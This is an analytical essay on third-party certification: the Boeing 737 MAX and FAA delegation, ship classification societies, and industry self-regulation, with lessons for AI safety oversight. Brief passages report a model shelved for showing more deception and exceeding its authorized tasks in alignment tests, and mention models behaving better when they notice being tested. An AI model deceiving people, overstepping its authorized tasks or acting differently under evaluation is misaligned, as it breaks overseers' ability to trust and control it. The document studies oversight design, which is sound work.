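The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose tend to rise in some steep maneuvers, and pilots felt the control column slacken where the rules require a smooth change in resistance. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

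In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". A typical pilot took about four seconds. Boeing cited this test in an internal document that it updated six times between 2015 and 2018. According to the House committee, several authorized representatives knew about the result, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

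The following year a group of employees met to decide how to describe the software. According to the minutes, "there may be greater certification and training impact" if they stressed that MCAS was new. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and its database entry for the meeting included the words "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The group decided to use the name MCAS internally and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing feature, speed trim. An authorized representative approved the plan. Boeing has since replied that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and expressly called it new. The committee accepts that some of Boeing's communications did so.

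In December 2015, an authorized representative asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off. The system continued to depend on one sensor. On the morning of March 30, 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it. That June, after a test pilot had struggled with MCAS in flight, a representative raised a concern about it activating repeatedly. Boeing concluded that repeated activation broke no requirement, made minor adjustments and did not pass the concern on.

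The written safety analysis also fell behind the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's system safety assessment covered MCAS only up to Revision C of its requirements, which dealt with high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified Revision E. Boeing had not updated the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. The FAA had at first planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself, but later delegated the review to Boeing.

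One calculation shows how much can depend on a technical choice that nobody outside the company examines closely. Boeing classed a certain MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-1,000 chance that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight range at the time:

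1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

With this credit, the system itself could fail 1,000 times as often as the limit seems to allow. The review team said this was not a standard approach, and that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run.

The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign because they took part in test flights it affected, but they did not tell the agency's other offices. The engineers who oversaw Boeing and the officials who set pilot training learned of the redesign only after the first crash. In both crashes, a faulty sensor gave MCAS false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

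The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, even though the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. An aircraft maker can therefore follow its regulator's procedures while the regulator misunderstands what it is approving. The international review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the inspector general and the international team also found that the FAA understood MCAS poorly and that Boeing's representatives lacked adequate protection.

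### Pressure on the people who sign

In November 2016, at the height of work on the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Among respondents, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX program later told the House committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of such pressure, and the inspector general concluded that the ODA's structure did not ensure that its staff were independent enough.

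A representative who feels pressure may still make the right finding, and the survey does not link any particular decision on MCAS to a threat. In the cases the committee documented, representatives mostly kept information inside Boeing because no rule required them to share it, or because colleagues had explained away their concerns. This looks more like the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found among auditors than intimidation. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that the older one offered some protection against this. Engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, a check that the engineer said no longer exists.

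Moving final approval from the company to the government would not alone have removed the pressure, because the regulator's own staff faced it too. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety organization that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that external pressure, for example from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the organization's 7,147 employees responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The House committee also found that senior FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787.

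### What Congress changed

Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that, even while the MAX was grounded, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act with support from both parties, as the House committee's chairmen noted in *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021).

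Several of the law's provisions match specific failures in the MAX case. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA must also approve each person a company selects for its ODA unit, though Boeing's representatives remain Boeing employees. It can fine a company whose managers interfere with these representatives' work.

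The law also created a panel of experts, which reported in 2024. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the panel credited Boeing with restructuring its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations were still listed as open in June 2026. One was to update the rule for certifying changes to existing models. That rule had allowed the MAX to win approval as a new version of an aircraft from 1967.

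Boeing has kept its delegated authority throughout, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years. The FAA had taken back a separate power, to certify that each finished aircraft is fit to fly, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. In late September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the two alternating weeks. The agency can now compare the planes Boeing passes with those its own inspectors pass, but this comparison covers how each plane is built and would not reveal a design flaw.

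### The case for delegation

American airlines became much safer while manufacturers approved much of their own work. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death while operating more than ten million flights a year. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. It made no recommendation for or against the ODA system itself, and said that even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved.

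This record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation caused the improvement, because pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also affect the figures. Much of the gain came before 2009, when the FAA finished introducing the ODA system, and the American figures leave out both MAX crashes, which happened abroad. The argument from expertise is stronger. A regulator that made every finding itself would need far more engineers. Until it hired them, it would either delay safe aircraft or approve documents it had no time to understand.

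AI developers can make the same argument from expertise, since their staff know their models best. But they do not yet have a comparable record, which aviation took decades of public accident investigations to establish.

### When a second test helps

A company's tests can fail the public in two ways that need different remedies. A conflict of interest may keep the company from reporting a hazard it has found, or the test may be unable to detect the hazard, in which case even an honest tester would miss it.

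Suppose that a test misses 30% of hazards. If a second test works differently, so that its misses are unrelated to those of the first, both will miss a hazard only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the second evaluator repeats the same test, it may miss exactly the same hazards, and the figure stays at 30%. Most real pairs of tests fall somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated tests to 1 for identical ones, and m is the share that each misses, then

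chance that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m).

If each test misses 30% of hazards and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 19.5% of hazards get past both tests, so the second test is worth much less than it appears.

Now add a motive. Suppose that the company reports only 80% of the hazards it finds, while an outsider reports everything.

| Who tests | Hazards that nobody reports |
|---|---|
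| The company, with one test | 44% |
| The company, with two unrelated tests | 27% |
| The company, and an outsider who repeats its test | 30% |
| The company, and an outsider with an unrelated test | 13% |

In this example, an outsider who repeats the company's test reveals every hazard the company found and concealed, but still misses those the test can't detect. A second test by the company does slightly better overall because it finds more hazards, even though the company still conceals a fifth of them. An outsider who runs a different test helps with both concealment and missed hazards.

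An outsider with access to Boeing's files would have found that one pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS activation. But Boeing also assumed that pilots would correct the plane's trim after each mistaken activation, so several activations would be no worse than one. That assumption was consistent with FAA guidance, which said that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. An FAA engineer with no loyalty to Boeing could therefore have reached the same wrong conclusion.

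### AI developers' reports on their own models

Freedman and Hadfield contrast AI developers' control over their own releases with aviation, where Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem could fly. The contrast is legally fair, but the MAX case shows that an outside authority can add little if it depends on the company to tell it what matters. Brundage and colleagues account for this concern in a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible and describe the lowest as the peak of current practice.

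Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a test of self-assessment because an outside evaluator later examined it. The report covered February to July, and one of the dangers it addressed was that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage the risks. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quoted the company as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with less conviction than before, partly because its models scored too well on its best tests for those tests to measure further progress.

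In a November review of the report, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment that month, based on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" compared its research in the summer with what it could do without AI, while METR compared the models' progress in October with an earlier period, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. But the understatement METR found suits a developer, since slower acceleration makes a rating of "low" easier to defend.

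The error may still have been honest. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered Anthropic's previous risk report, had already identified two weaknesses in the company's method. Anthropic relied partly on staff surveys, which METR's own research had shown are hard to answer accurately. Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that watches for full automation could miss a doubling of research speed in good faith, and an outsider who repeated its staff survey might miss it too. Anthropic did respond to criticism, since METR (2026) expected it to revise the public version of that earlier report.

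The August report also contained admissions that a company intent on looking good would have left out. Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. This improved his opinion of Anthropic, on the assumption that it was not silently omitting the worst. Outsiders cannot easily check that assumption. Anthropic even redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of METR's assessment, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers must then trust METR's account of evidence that Anthropic controls.

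Developers' own tests can also lead them to act against their short-term commercial interests. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

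This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence of how strict they are. In the earlier decision rule, the threshold was 10% for a neutral certifier and 14% for a company judging its own model. Either would have rejected a model with a 20% chance of being unsafe, so a single rejection cannot distinguish them. Any model that OpenAI approved at 12% would distinguish them, but the public does not see those figures. OpenAI may also have lost fairly little by holding back GPT-6.1, because it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back. A model that was dangerous only to people who never bought it would be a harder test.

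### A ruling on a rival is also a ruling on oneself

If a developer that certifies other companies' models fails a rival's model for a particular fault, customers and regulators will ask whether the developer's own models have the same fault. If Boeing had certified Airbus planes and ruled that flight-control software must not depend on a single sensor, it would have had trouble defending its own MCAS software, which relied on one sensor.

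This changes the certifier's incentives. In the decision rule, suppose the certifier still gains 40 from failing a rival but would lose 100 if its own model turned out to share the fault.

| Chance that the certifier's own model has the fault | Expected net gain from failing the rival | Fails the rival when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 6% |
| 20% | 20 | 8% |
| 40% | 0 | 10% |
| 60% | −20 | 12% |

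The certifier is too strict about faults that only its rivals have and too lenient about those it probably shares. At 40% the two motives happen to cancel out. Self-interest can therefore restrain a certifier that would otherwise invent objections to a competitor's model, but only if someone holds it to its own precedents. If it can keep its own results private, or argue that its model is a special case, the loss of 100 disappears and the threshold returns to 6%.

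An AI developer that certifies others' models would be most lenient about weaknesses common across the industry, because those are the ones it is most likely to share. If its own models sometimes notice that they are being tested and behave better as a result, it has little reason to fail other models for doing the same. It would benefit more from basing the standard on problems it has already solved, so that other developers were measured against its own progress.

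A developer that certifies other companies' models with its own internal tests also spreads the blind spots of those tests. Suppose five developers each use a different test, and each test misses 30% of hazards. If the misses are unrelated, a hazard common to all five companies' models would escape every test only about 0.24% of the time. If all five rely on the certifier's test, the hazard would escape 30% of the time, and all five models would be certified as safe despite it.

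## Ship classification societies and the power of the owner to switch

Shipping has long relied on outside bodies called classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and certify that ships meet them. Unlike Boeing, whose own employees approved much of the 737 MAX, a society doesn't build what it certifies, so it has no product of its own to defend and no competitor's ship to keep off the market. But the shipowner pays the society and can switch to another if its demands become expensive.

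### What a class certificate covers

A classification society sets standards for ships, evaluates ships against them and certifies those that comply. *Classification societies* (2022), a guide from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), describes the process. The society reviews the plans for a new ship, sends surveyors to the shipyard and to the factories that make the steel and engines, and attends the sea trials. If the ship meets the society's rules, the society issues a class certificate. Surveyors then return on a five-year cycle. An annual survey may take only a few hours, but the renewal survey every fifth year can take several weeks and may include ultrasonic measurements of the steel's thickness.

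Surveyors check samples because nobody could examine every part of a large ship. Between surveys, they depend on the owner to report damage, much as the FAA depended on Boeing. IACS therefore warns that a class certificate attests only that the ship complies with the society's own rules, and is not a warranty of safety.

Insurers, cargo owners, ship buyers and the companies that charter ships still rely on the certificate, according to De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies*. Governments rely on the societies too. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, must make sure it meets international safety rules, but many flag states lack the staff to inspect ships around the world. They authorize societies to do it for them as "recognized organizations", and IACS's *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022) notes that EU member states also do this.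 The same surveyor often checks a ship against both the society's rules and the government's in a single visit.

A ship that loses its class can do very little business. If the owner misses the deadline for a periodic survey, the society automatically suspends the ship's class and withdraws it after six months. The society publishes the decision and tells the flag state, which generally cancels the ship's safety certificates for construction and equipment. However, the owner can usually look for another certifier. IACS members class more than 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade, but over 50 organizations worldwide offer some form of classification.

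### Underwriters, shipowners and the first registers

In 1760 the marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to have ships assessed before they insured them. Their earliest surviving register, covering 1764 to 1766, graded each hull A, E, I, O or U and its equipment good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the words for equipment, which is where the expression "A1" comes from.

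The underwriters who insured the ships paid for this register and used it themselves, so they had good reason to want it accurate. An underwriter who charged a sound ship's premium for a rotten one would lose money. But a low grade justified a higher premium, so too harsh a grade hurt the owner more than the underwriter. In the late 1790s the underwriters began to grade ships mainly by age and where they were built, favoring those from the Thames. A well-kept ship built elsewhere could lose its top grade while it was still sound.

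Shipowners responded in 1799 with their own register. A high grade made a ship cheaper to insure and easier to fill with cargo, so the owners had as much reason to grade generously as the underwriters had to grade strictly. The underwriters' green book and the shipowners' red book competed for more than 30 years, and the rivalry nearly bankrupted both.

In 1834 the two sides merged their registers into Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping. Its committee had eight underwriters, eight shipowners and eight merchants, so no group could win a vote alone. The merchants wanted their cargo to arrive, but they also wanted cheap freight, which very strict rules would have made harder to find. The new society published rules for building and surveying ships that same year. Classification societies no longer grade ships, which today are either in class or out of it. According to the University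 of Greenwich, the societies moved from grading ships to setting standards as they spread during the nineteenth century.

The mixed committee gave people who would suffer from a bad certificate a say in how the society judged ships, but it could not stop owners from switching to another society. Bureau Veritas had opened in Antwerp in 1828, and Italian, American, Norwegian, German and Japanese societies followed before the end of the century.

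### Why an owner changes societies

Suppose a ship's classification society would require $3 million of new steel at the next survey, another society would accept $1 million of repairs, and switching costs $300,000. The owner would save $1.7 million by switching. If the first society wants to keep the client, it can require no more than $1.3 million of work. The possibility of switching can therefore weaken a survey even if the owner never leaves, as rating shopping weakened credit ratings. An owner with a large fleet has even more influence, because one dispute could cost the society the fees from every ship.

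Owners may also switch to avoid port inspectors, who consider a ship's flag and society when choosing which ships to board. This could lead an owner to a society with a better record, which may also be stricter. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, examined six years of inspection records for 7,500 ships. They modeled changes of flag and society together, since an owner may make both for the same reason. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change either one, as were ships that had changed before.

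We would expect this if owners of poor ships were looking for easier treatment, but it doesn't prove that they got it. Owners also sell old ships, and the buyer may prefer the society that classes the rest of its fleet. To show that the new society was more lenient, researchers would have to compare what the old and new societies required of the same ship.

Flags are even easier to change. According to Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet*, 36% of the vessels sanctioned in 2025 had already changed flags, and the average time to the first change had fallen from 85 days to 45. These owners were presumably trying to avoid sanctions rather than repairs, but a shipowner who wants a more accommodating government can evidently find one within weeks.

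### The *Erika* and the French courts

On December 11, 1999, the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, suffered a structural failure in bad weather in the Bay of Biscay while carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil from Dunkirk to Livorno. It sank the next day, and the oil fouled hundreds of kilometers of French coast. The Italian society RINA had certified the ship. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika’s wake* reported that four societies had classed the ship at different times, and that critics thought changing societies was too easy.

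MarineLink's *RINA Says Hull Crack Caused Erika's Doom* (2000) reported that RINA's own inquiry blamed a small structural failure or leak low in the hull, followed by cracking. Experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion inside the ballast tanks, which hold seawater to steady the ship. According to ITIC, a marine insurer, they considered the corrosion far worse than any classification society should accept and said RINA should have been able to detect it in its 1999 surveys.

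The oil company Total chartered the *Erika* and also inspected it under its own "vetting" procedure. According to the CML CMI Database, which summarizes maritime cases, the courts found that a proper inspection would have shown the ship to be unfit for the Atlantic during storms. Total had every reason to avoid a spill, but its inspection failed to make up for the certifier's mistake.

French courts convicted RINA, Total and the heads of the companies that owned and managed the ship of causing pollution. An international convention normally directs claims for oil spills to the shipowner and protects several other parties. In 2012 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, held that this protection does not cover people who act recklessly, knowing that damage will probably result. It left RINA's civil liability in place and overturned a ruling that had spared Total from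 liability. IOPC Funds (2019), the international body that compensates victims of oil spills, puts the damages at €203.8 million, including €4.3 million for purely ecological harm. RINA and the other defendants were jointly liable, so a victim could claim the full amount from any of them.

### The *Prestige* and the American courts

The *Prestige* spilled even more oil when it sank off Spain in November 2002. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a nonprofit society, had classed the tanker since its launch in 1976, so this case did not involve switching societies. But the court record shows how slowly societies can tighten their rules when they compete for clients.

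After the tanker *Erika* sank, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) proposed in February 2000 that the leading societies adopt several new rules together, according to *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping*, a US appeals court opinion (Livingston, 2012). ABS said in a press release that they needed to do so "immediately". One rule would have required two surveyors at major surveys of older ships, and another a computer analysis of where an old ship's structure was likely to weaken. The other societies rejected some of the proposals and postponed or weakened others. ABS did not adopt any of them on its own. The opinion doesn't explain why, but if it had, owners of old tankers could have switched to a society that required less.

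The *Prestige* had its last major survey in Guangzhou, China, between April 2 and May 19, 2001. No more than one surveyor was present at a time, and the rule requiring two did not take effect until July 1. ABS headquarters renewed the certificate on May 24, a day after receiving summaries of the surveyors' reports, including a summary of the steel measurements. ABS had also announced that it was reviewing the records of the 900 ships in its class that were over 20 years old, but it never reviewed them in any meaningful way.

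ABS had a commercial interest in the computer analysis, because a for-profit subsidiary sold it to shipowners. The owners of the *Prestige* never bought an analysis, but the subsidiary had analyzed two tankers built to essentially the same plans. ABS did not pass those results to the surveyors who examined the *Prestige*. Its chief surveyor testified that ships of the same design can wear differently depending on their cargo and routes.

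*Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al* (Swain, 2010), the trial court's ruling, puts the damages Spain sought at more than $1 billion. The trial court held that ABS owed Spain no duty of the kind it claimed. The appeals court left this question open and ruled for ABS because Spain had too little evidence of recklessness. Spain had conceded that ordinary negligence would not be enough. The court also noted that one of the proposed rules, annual inspection of ballast tanks, would not have covered the tank where the failure began, because that tank could carry either ballast or cargo.

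The court counted it in ABS's favor that no society at the time used this kind of software to survey ships already in service, but added that common practice does not settle whether a practice is safe. Giving weight to common practice can still protect certifiers that write their own rules, because if all of them put off a precaution, each can cite the others in its defense.

De Bruyne argues that the threat of lawsuits could make societies more careful, but that their work for governments may weaken this threat. English courts have been reluctant to hold societies liable for other people's financial losses, partly because the courts regard them as nonprofit bodies that serve public safety. The highest Dutch court rejected a claim over a vessel whose corroded bottom caused it to capsize a year after a society had certified it. A society acting for a flag state may also try to claim that state's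 immunity from foreign courts. The risk of liability therefore depends heavily on where the damage happens and who sues.

### Rules for the certifiers

Under the European Union's current rules, which date from 2009, shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a recognized organization, and the organization may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. It also may not inspect a ship if it has business, personal or family ties to the owner. The European Commission can fine an organization that fails in its duties or withdraw its recognition. These rules limit ownership ties and dependence on a single client, but the shipowner still chooses the society and pays its fee, so the society still has a reason to be lenient.

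The EU also limits what an owner can gain by switching. The old society must give the new one the ship's full history, and the new one may not issue certificates until the owner has completed any overdue surveys and repairs. In the earlier example, once the first society's deadline for the $3 million of repairs has passed, leaving no longer saves the owner anything. But an owner who expects a demand for repairs can still leave before the survey. The IACS members' own transfer agreement requires a satisfactory survey before the new society accepts the ship.

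Common rules also leave societies less room to compete on leniency. Since April 2006, IACS members have applied the same structural rules to new bulk carriers and double-hulled oil tankers, and no member may opt out. Societies can still differ in how strictly their surveyors apply the rules. Such cooperation may also help established societies keep others out. In 2009, after the European Commission investigated whether IACS had done this, the association made binding commitments to open its technical work to nonmembers and to judge membership applicants by objective criteria.

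Every IACS member must pass quality audits, and an international resolution requires independent auditors to certify the quality systems of societies that work for flag states. Auditors can discover that a society doesn't train its surveyors or keep proper records. But they may miss a bad judgment about one ship, and peer reviews of accounting firms have a similar limit.

### Inspectors who neither build nor certify

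Port inspections, known as port state control, provide a check on individual ships. Officials of the country a ship is visiting can board it without an invitation, list its deficiencies and detain it until the owner fixes the serious ones. They work for neither the owner nor the society. Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking* reports that German officials carry out about 1,000 to 1,300 of these inspections a year. They find deficiencies on around half of the ships and detain about 4%.

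European countries and Canada coordinate ship inspections under the Paris MoU agreement, which publishes results each year and ranks both flag states and classification societies. Laursen (2012) reported in *Flag and Class* that it introduced another list of poor performers in 2012, focused on the societies' role. Since inspectors also consider a ship's society when they decide which ships to board, a careless society can delay its clients' ships in port. This gives owners a commercial reason to prefer a strict one.

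The evidence that inspections improve ships is encouraging but incomplete. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff analyzed Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found that, across 874 repeat inspections, the number of deficiencies fell by 63% from one inspection to the next. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because a ship with an unusually bad result will tend to do better next time. The study also measured deficiencies rather than accidents, and other data suggest that a ship's past detentions are a poor predictor of its risk of a very serious accident.

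Strict inspections may also push bad ships elsewhere. TradeWinds reported a warning that some of the riskiest ships end up in the Indian Ocean because Europe and the United States have forced them out. In 2023, regional detention rates ranged from 0.61% to more than 4%. A low rate could mean that a region's ships are good or that its inspectors are lax, so a fair comparison of certifiers requires inspectors to apply the same standard.

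It is harder to tell whether the EU's independence rules made certificates more accurate. Large oil spills from tankers have become much rarer, but they were already declining before the *Erika* sank, and governments were replacing single-hulled tankers with safer double-hulled ones over the same period.

### What AI could borrow from shipping

IACS does not accept any society that shipowners or shipbuilders control, or that has interests in them. Under a similar rule for AI, a standards body controlled by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not certify models. Such a body would be more like the shipowners' register of 1799, whose founders also graded their competitors' ships. A mixed committee like the one of 1834 could give seats to hospitals, banks and other users that a bad certificate would harm. But a dangerous model could also harm people who never used it, as the *Erika* harmed people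 on the French coast who had no connection with the ship, and somebody would have to represent them too.

If AI developers can choose among certifiers, a transfer rule would be useful and add little work. It would require a new certifier to obtain the previous one's findings and make sure the developer had dealt with them. The difficulty is deciding when a model still counts as the same one. A ship keeps one identification number for life, even if its name, owner and flag change, but a developer can retrain a model slightly, rename it and present it as a new product. Unresolved findings would therefore have to follow the developer to its later models as well.

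Government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute are the closest equivalent to port inspectors, since they neither build frontier models nor sell certificates. But they usually need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, whereas a port inspector can simply board the ship. Ships also have to enter port to unload, while a developer can offer a model over the internet from another country. A government that wanted similar power would have to make access to its market depend on inspection and be able to enforce that.

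AI also lacks shipping's long record of accidents and detentions. Suppose inspectors detain 2% of one society's ships and 4% of another's. After 5,000 inspections of each, they would have detained about 100 ships from the first and 200 from the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance. An AI certifier might pass only 100 or so models in a decade, and among so few the same doubling could easily be due to chance, as with the lenient certifier described earlier.

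Counting smaller faults would reveal a difference sooner, because they are much more common. If inspectors found faults in 20 of 40 models from one certifier and 32 of 40 from the other, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in 200 times if the certifiers were equally good. Inspectors would need to check every model for the same faults, and those faults would have to make serious harm more likely. Port inspectors check ships against international conventions, but there is no agreed equivalent for frontier AI yet.

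## Safety bodies run by the companies they oversee

Frontier AI has no common standard, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to write one. Their planned body, SAFA, would be a self-regulatory organization, which makes and enforces rules for an industry and depends on that industry's firms for money or leadership. American stockbrokers and nuclear plant operators have run such bodies for decades.

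### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that polices US stockbrokers. The federal government would oversee the new body, and AI companies would provide most of the money. The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as "frontier-class", and developers would submit those models for testing up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US market.

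Hassabis expected the body to depend on the companies at first, developing its initial tests in consultation with them and only later building secret tests that developers could not train their models to pass. It might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that independent members should form a majority of the board and that he hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

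The proposal was popular with other technology executives. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, listed Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters and noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called it thoughtful. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Trump administration was considering such a body under the SEC, which also supervises FINRA.

The federal part of the plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account of the same events, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

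The companies have confirmed little of what followed. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Unnamed people told The Information about the name SAFA, its functions and the decision to proceed without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

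SAFA would reportedly support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises. It would also decide which outside auditors are qualified, making it both a standard-setter and an accreditor. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, who could join, or how it would divide the work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The reports do not describe any power to punish a company that ignores its rules.

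The list of possible leaders already raises questions about conflicts of interest. 李 names Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano as candidates for scientific adviser, though the group had not formally approached everyone on its list. Christiano would advise on rules for a company whose foundation he helps govern, and Barnes would advise a body that decides whether evaluators such as METR may do audits. The group presumably considered them because both know the subject unusually well.

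### How FINRA works

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so a brokerage that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot simply leave, whereas a shipowner can leave a classification society. Members pay fees based on their revenue, trading and staff numbers. They elect some of the board, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms, but board members from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it.

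FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them or rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA fines or suspends can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its officers. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel one brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised.

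Even so, critics consider FINRA too lenient with large firms. Kahn quotes its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, as saying that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". It labeled none in the first year, although SLCG, a consulting firm, identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes and worked only from public information, so its count may be too high. Even if it is, FINRA was at least slow to use its power.

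### When the dealers had too much influence

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), failed badly as a regulator even though the SEC oversaw it. The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded there. These dealers, called market makers, buy shares at one price, sell them at a slightly higher one, and keep the difference, or spread.

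In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, whose prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd number of eighths, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid $125 more at a spread of 25 cents than at 12.5 cents.

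The SEC investigated and, in findings published in August 1996, concluded that the NASD had seen evidence of the pricing practice as early as 1990 and had failed to look into it properly. Market makers had too much influence over the committees that brought disciplinary cases and those that shaped trading rules. The NASD was lax with dealers who refused to honor their quoted prices or reported their trades late.

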